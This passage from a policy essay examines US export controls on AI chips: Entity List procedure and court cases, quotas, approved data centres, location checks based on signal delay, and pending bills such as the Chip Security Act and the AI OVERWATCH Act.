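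In June 2024 BIS tried listing addresses as well as companies. It added eight in Hong Kong that many suspected front companies shared, so sellers need a licence to supply almost anyone registered there. A front company can no longer avoid the requirement by changing its name and keeping its address, but honest companies that use the same registration agent face it too. The Affiliates Rule would automatically cover subsidiaries of listed companies, and Koren and Spicher estimate that it would affect about 20,000 in China alone. However, it would miss a company like Nettrix if the founders held the shares themselves.

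### Secret evidence and the courts

A company that wants to leave the list has to write to the committee's chair and argue against evidence it hasn't seen. BIS estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours. That may be enough to correct a mistaken address, but Zhipu would first have to guess which of its projects the committee considered military. The 30-day limit for a vote starts only when the chair circulates the request, and the chair has no deadline for circulating it. The company can't appeal the result through BIS's ordinary process.

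Courts offer listed companies little more help. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, sued after BIS listed it in 2020 over alleged forced labour, which the company denied. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Export Control Reform Act bars the usual claim that an agency acted unreasonably. The company could win only by showing that BIS had clearly exceeded its legal powers, which the court found it was unlikely to do.

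Ordinary court review can overturn a blacklisting, as cases involving the Pentagon's separate lists show. In 2021 a judge blocked the Pentagon from restricting investment in Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker. The Pentagon's evidence included an award that Xiaomi's founder had received from a Chinese ministry and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. The judge found this inadequate, and the Pentagon soon dropped the designation. But in 2025 judges upheld the Pentagon's listings of the sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI.

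A company with property in the United States has a better constitutional claim. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the same appeals court ruled that a Chinese-owned American company had a right to see the unclassified evidence before the government made it give up its wind farms in Oregon. Most companies on the Entity List have no comparable American property, and courts have generally held that foreigners without ties to the United States can't claim this protection.

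Officials mainly reply that a warning would let a company stockpile chips, and there is good evidence for this. In May 2020 the United States announced that it would cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, but allowed 120 days to finish existing orders. Huawei spent the summer buying as many chips as TSMC and others could deliver. Officials also say that disclosing their evidence could expose informants or intercepted messages.

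The risk that a company will stockpile American goods justifies listing it without warning, but it doesn't justify withholding the unclassified evidence afterwards, when suppliers have already stopped selling to the company. The truce has weakened the stockpiling argument further, because DeepSeek and CXMT have known from press reports since June 2026 that the committee approved their listing, and they have had months to buy whatever American goods they can still get.

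## Proposals to replace judgment with fixed rules or verification

An exporter that can't predict a licence decision and a company that can't see why BIS blacklisted it both depend on officials' judgment. Four groups of proposals would either reduce how much officials have to judge or give part of that judgment to someone else.

### Quotas and exemptions for small orders

Under a quota, officials check whether a buyer has used up its share instead of judging whether to trust it. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, set its quotas in TPP. Each Tier 2 country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 49,900 H200s. Outside that allocation, a supplier could send any one buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year after notifying BIS. Some quotas applied to companies. For example, an approved cloud company from an allied country could put no more than 7% of its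 AI computing power in any single Tier 2 country.

The Biden administration wrote these limits. The AI developer Anthropic supported them but wanted a lower limit on small orders to make smuggling harder.

A published number removes most of the doubt about the decision, because a supplier can work out in advance whether an order will go through. It doesn't resolve doubt about the facts, and a dishonest buyer can do the same calculation. The small-order limit of 26.9 million TPP equals 1,699 H200s, which would cost about $58 million at Megaspeed's average of $34,000 per chip. A smuggler with three front companies could order 1,699 for each and receive 5,097 chips without a single licence application. If BIS cut the limit to 100 chips, the smuggler would need 51 front companies, each with its own bank account and plausible premises, while a Thai hospital that wanted two eight-chip servers could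 still buy them. A low limit therefore keeps much of the benefit of a published number, but someone still has to notice that the 51 companies share an owner.

Governments outside the top tier disliked being ranked. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 2, and the European Commission replied in January 2025 that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. Defenders of the rule could answer that an agreement with Washington allowed a government to double its allocation, and that a published quota at least gave it something definite to negotiate over.

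Quotas also go out of date. The quota of 26.9 million TPP covers 1,699 H200s but only 498 B300s, so BIS would have to keep revising it or let the exemption cover fewer chips with each generation.

### Approving data centres in advance

In October 2024 BIS opened its "validated end user" programme to data centres outside the arms-embargoed countries. BIS had used the programme since 2007, mainly for factories in China. Once BIS approves an operator's application, suppliers can ship chips to that operator without a separate licence for each order.

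To apply, the operator must describe its owners, current and expected customers, physical security, controls on who can log in, and network equipment suppliers. It must also keep records, report to BIS on its chips and customers, and let American officials visit.

This lets a seller check a list instead of investigating. BIS becomes responsible for resolving doubts about the facts, and it examines the operator thoroughly once instead of briefly many times. The operator also gets more predictable answers on later orders.

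Supporters disagree about how strict the conditions should be. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls on China, said in a May 2025 comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the cybersecurity standards should cover contractors and communications links as well as the data centre. It also said BIS should prioritise countries that screen foreign investment and align their export controls with America's.

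The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as introduced, would create a similar status for American companies. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to its own data centres in most countries without the usual licences. The company would have to keep more than half of its computing power in the United States and pass yearly audits or attestations. Owners based in China or another country of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. TikTok's US business, in which ByteDance holds 19.9%, would exceed that limit.

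Operators have had little chance to use the data-centre programme. BIS opened it only fifteen weeks before rewriting it in the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later announced that it wouldn't enforce the new version. No data-centre operator is publicly known to have won approval. The large Gulf deals went ahead under individual authorisations instead.

An operator can take on new owners or tenants after BIS approves it. BIS requires reports and can withdraw the approval, but that power brings back some of the uncertainty that approval was supposed to remove. Samsung and SK Hynix had held validated status for their Chinese chip factories for years when BIS announced in August 2025 that it would end that status, and they then had to negotiate yearly licences. Small operators also complain about the cost of the paperwork and security, which a company with ten servers can't spread over thousands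 of orders.

### Checking where chips are after delivery

The simplest check is to inspect the servers in person. Inspectors who switch machines on need to test only a fairly small sample to catch dummies like those alleged in the Super Micro case. If 50 of a customer's 500 servers are dummies, testing 20 at random gives about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

That calculation fails if the operator chooses the 20 or has a week to prepare. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes this complaint about the main bill on the subject, which mentions "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or short-notice. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is standard in arms control.

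Sellers could also report the serial number of every chip each time it changes hands. This would connect records that chipmakers, server makers and distributors now keep separately. But labels are weak evidence, since prosecutors allege that people in the Super Micro case used a hair dryer to move them onto dummy machines. An identity number stored inside the chip is much harder to copy, but someone has to turn the chip on to read it.

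#### Measuring distance by delay

A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (ms). The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows the chip to be at most 150 kilometres away:

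maximum distance = 300 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

| Round-trip time | Farthest the chip can be | Could it be in mainland China or Hainan? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 750 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | No |
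| 20 ms | 3,000 km | Yes |

Light travels about a third more slowly in ordinary optical fibre than in a vacuum, and cables don't run straight, so the chip is probably much closer than the limit set by the full speed of light. A cautious checker still uses that limit, because a smuggler might use a radio link.

A smuggler can add delay to a chip's reply but can't remove it, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Kuala Lumpur. A slow or missing reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. A reply after 20 ms may come from China or from a congested network in Malaysia, and a chip that never replies may be in a Chinese laboratory or in a crate. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply to a landmark there has to arrive within about a millisecond to be much help in ruling out China, unless other landmarks narrow the area.

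The method depends on the key staying secret. Anyone who extracted it from a smuggled chip could put it in an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, and that computer would answer on time.

The location test shows only where a chip is, so an H200 in Kuala Lumpur will pass even if a team in Shenzhen is using it remotely.

#### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks of this kind. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to the legislative news site Legis1, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips, starting with location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. The bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* lists the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances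 in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

Sponsors then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The most detailed version from that stage is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June. It would give Commerce a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

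The word "mechanism" covers on-site audits, statements by a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks based on signal delay. Commerce could require different mechanisms in different regions, so an American cloud company in Norway might only have to sign a statement, while a new company in Malaysia might have to undergo location checks. Commerce could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, which would provide much of the list of importers that Malaysia's trade minister has been asking for.

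On 8 December House leaders added the Chip Security Act to the final text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). They also added two related bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days. As of 9 December neither chamber had voted on this text, and its wording may differ from the June version.

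The checks would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, costing $12 million in total up to 2031. That is roughly the price of 350 chips at Megaspeed's average price per chip. Ten people could process reports from software, but they couldn't inspect many data centres in person.

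#### Nvidia's software and the industry's doubts

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that can estimate a chip's location, partly from how long the chip takes to reply to Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install it, and Nvidia presents it mainly as a way for data-centre owners to monitor the health of their machines. Smugglers won't install it voluntarily, so it does little against them unless sellers or governments make it a condition of sale.

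The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade group, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Nvidia's own software makes it hard to argue that the basic technique is infeasible, but it doesn't show whether the technique would withstand an attacker who owns the chip.

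#### Security and privacy

Any software that reports to an outside server gives hackers something to attack. Foreign customers may also fear that a chip able to report its location could later do more, such as shut down on orders from Washington. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, they cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should never have them.

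The June version of the bill responds to these fears by stating that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, hardware changes for location checks, or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that location checks by ping protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance.

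That description is fair for the ping, since a circle 750 kilometres in radius gives American officials less information than the shipping address does. It is less convincing for the register, which would show Commerce how many chips each foreign company has and where. A data-centre operator might reasonably worry more about that information leaking to a competitor than about the ping.

### Giving Congress a say, or BIS more staff

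The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in licensing decisions. As introduced, it would require BIS to send Congress each application it planned to approve for advanced AI chips going to China or another country of concern, or to companies headquartered there. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by passing a joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, compares this with the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the bill's other supporters include the conservative think tank American Compass and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

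Before a sale, officials would also have to certify, among other things, that approving the licence won't reduce America's lead over the buyer's country in installed computing power. Read literally, this rules out almost any sale to China, since every chip installed there narrows the gap a little. Officials would have to certify too that there is enough of every major component, including high-bandwidth memory, to meet all American demand. If IFP is right about the memory shortage, no official could honestly certify that for newly made H200s.

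The bill also limits memory and interconnect bandwidth, so it covers the H20. It would cancel existing licences for Chinese buyers and suspend new ones until the administration sent Congress a national security strategy.

On 21 January 2026, the committee approved an amended version that would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). By December the minimum had fallen to 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, which overlaps with what the Remote Access Security Act is meant to allow.

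The ban would settle the question for Blackwell chips while it lasts. For other chips, congressional review would make a licence harder to predict, because an exporter that had satisfied BIS would then wait another 30 days while lawmakers considered the licence. But the review could give outsiders more information, as the House committee's release of the H200 records did.

Congress would find it hard to stop a sale, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by joint resolution. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. Supporters can reply that Congress also has influence before a formal vote. Senior members of the relevant committees have often delayed or changed arms sales by objecting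 early, when the administration still wanted their goodwill. But this is private bargaining, which is one of the things that makes chip licences unpredictable now.

Others would keep the decision at BIS and give it more staff. The Congressional Budget Office put the average cost of a BIS employee at $240,000 a year, so 100 more would cost $24 million a year, or about a tenth of the bureau's 2026 budget. The new staff could check addresses, visit data centres and shorten the queue for ordinary exporters, but they would not shorten delays caused by bargaining.

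Better information would also help BIS. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but the House hasn't acted on it. Paying for tips seems a cheap way to reduce doubt about the facts, since the people who allegedly prepared the dummy servers knew more than any inspector.

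### What each side wants

Nvidia wants looser controls, arguing that sales keep the world's developers on American technology. In 2025 it led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that kept the Gain AI Act out of the defence bill. The act would have given American customers first claim on scarce chips. Nvidia offers voluntary verification software but rejects kill switches. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a June 2026 letter in which several other technology companies backed the Chip Security Act and disputed that it would hurt foreign sales.

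Most advocates of tighter control say they want more sales to friendly countries as well as fewer to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which feed smuggling. The June version of the bill takes up this idea by having Commerce consider whether it could relax the rules for chips with security mechanisms. It doesn't require Commerce to relax them, so buyers might have to accept tracking and still need a licence.

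The governments of buying countries care about supply and about who makes the decisions. Singapore has asked for "trusted access", and Malaysia wants to enforce the rules without turning away Chinese investors. G42 accepted American security and reporting conditions in return for chips, which suggests that some buyers would accept verification if it came with a dependable supply. Beijing rejects all three bills outright. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported its objection in July, when senators were preparing to add the bills to the Senate's defence bill.

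### Cases that every proposal leaves open

If a Chinese developer rents 700 H200s in Norway, it stays below the remote access threshold, and all the chips are where the supplier said they would be. The provider still has to work out whether the developer is renting another 700 elsewhere and linking the two sites. Location checks don't help with this, and a customer can deceive an approved operator as easily as an unapproved one. None of the proposals would alert the provider when a customer switches from a shopping recommender to a language model.

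Ownership would also remain difficult to judge. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, uses the term "ultimate parent company" without defining it, so the Singapore firm that three Chinese companies own equally would be as hard to classify as it is today.

The new checks mostly don't cover weaker chips, because both bills leave out chips that the maker doesn't design or market for data centres. A supplier would still face the same questions about the Chinese university that wants 40 workstation cards for medical imaging and has a missile laboratory down the corridor. The same questions would remain for chips already abroad, at least until someone resells them or moves them to another country.

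A transcription company in Chengdu with one naval contract could stay within a quota, pass an inspection, keep its H200s in the registered building and answer every location-check ping within a few milliseconds. BIS or Congress would still have to decide how much military business a buyer may have.
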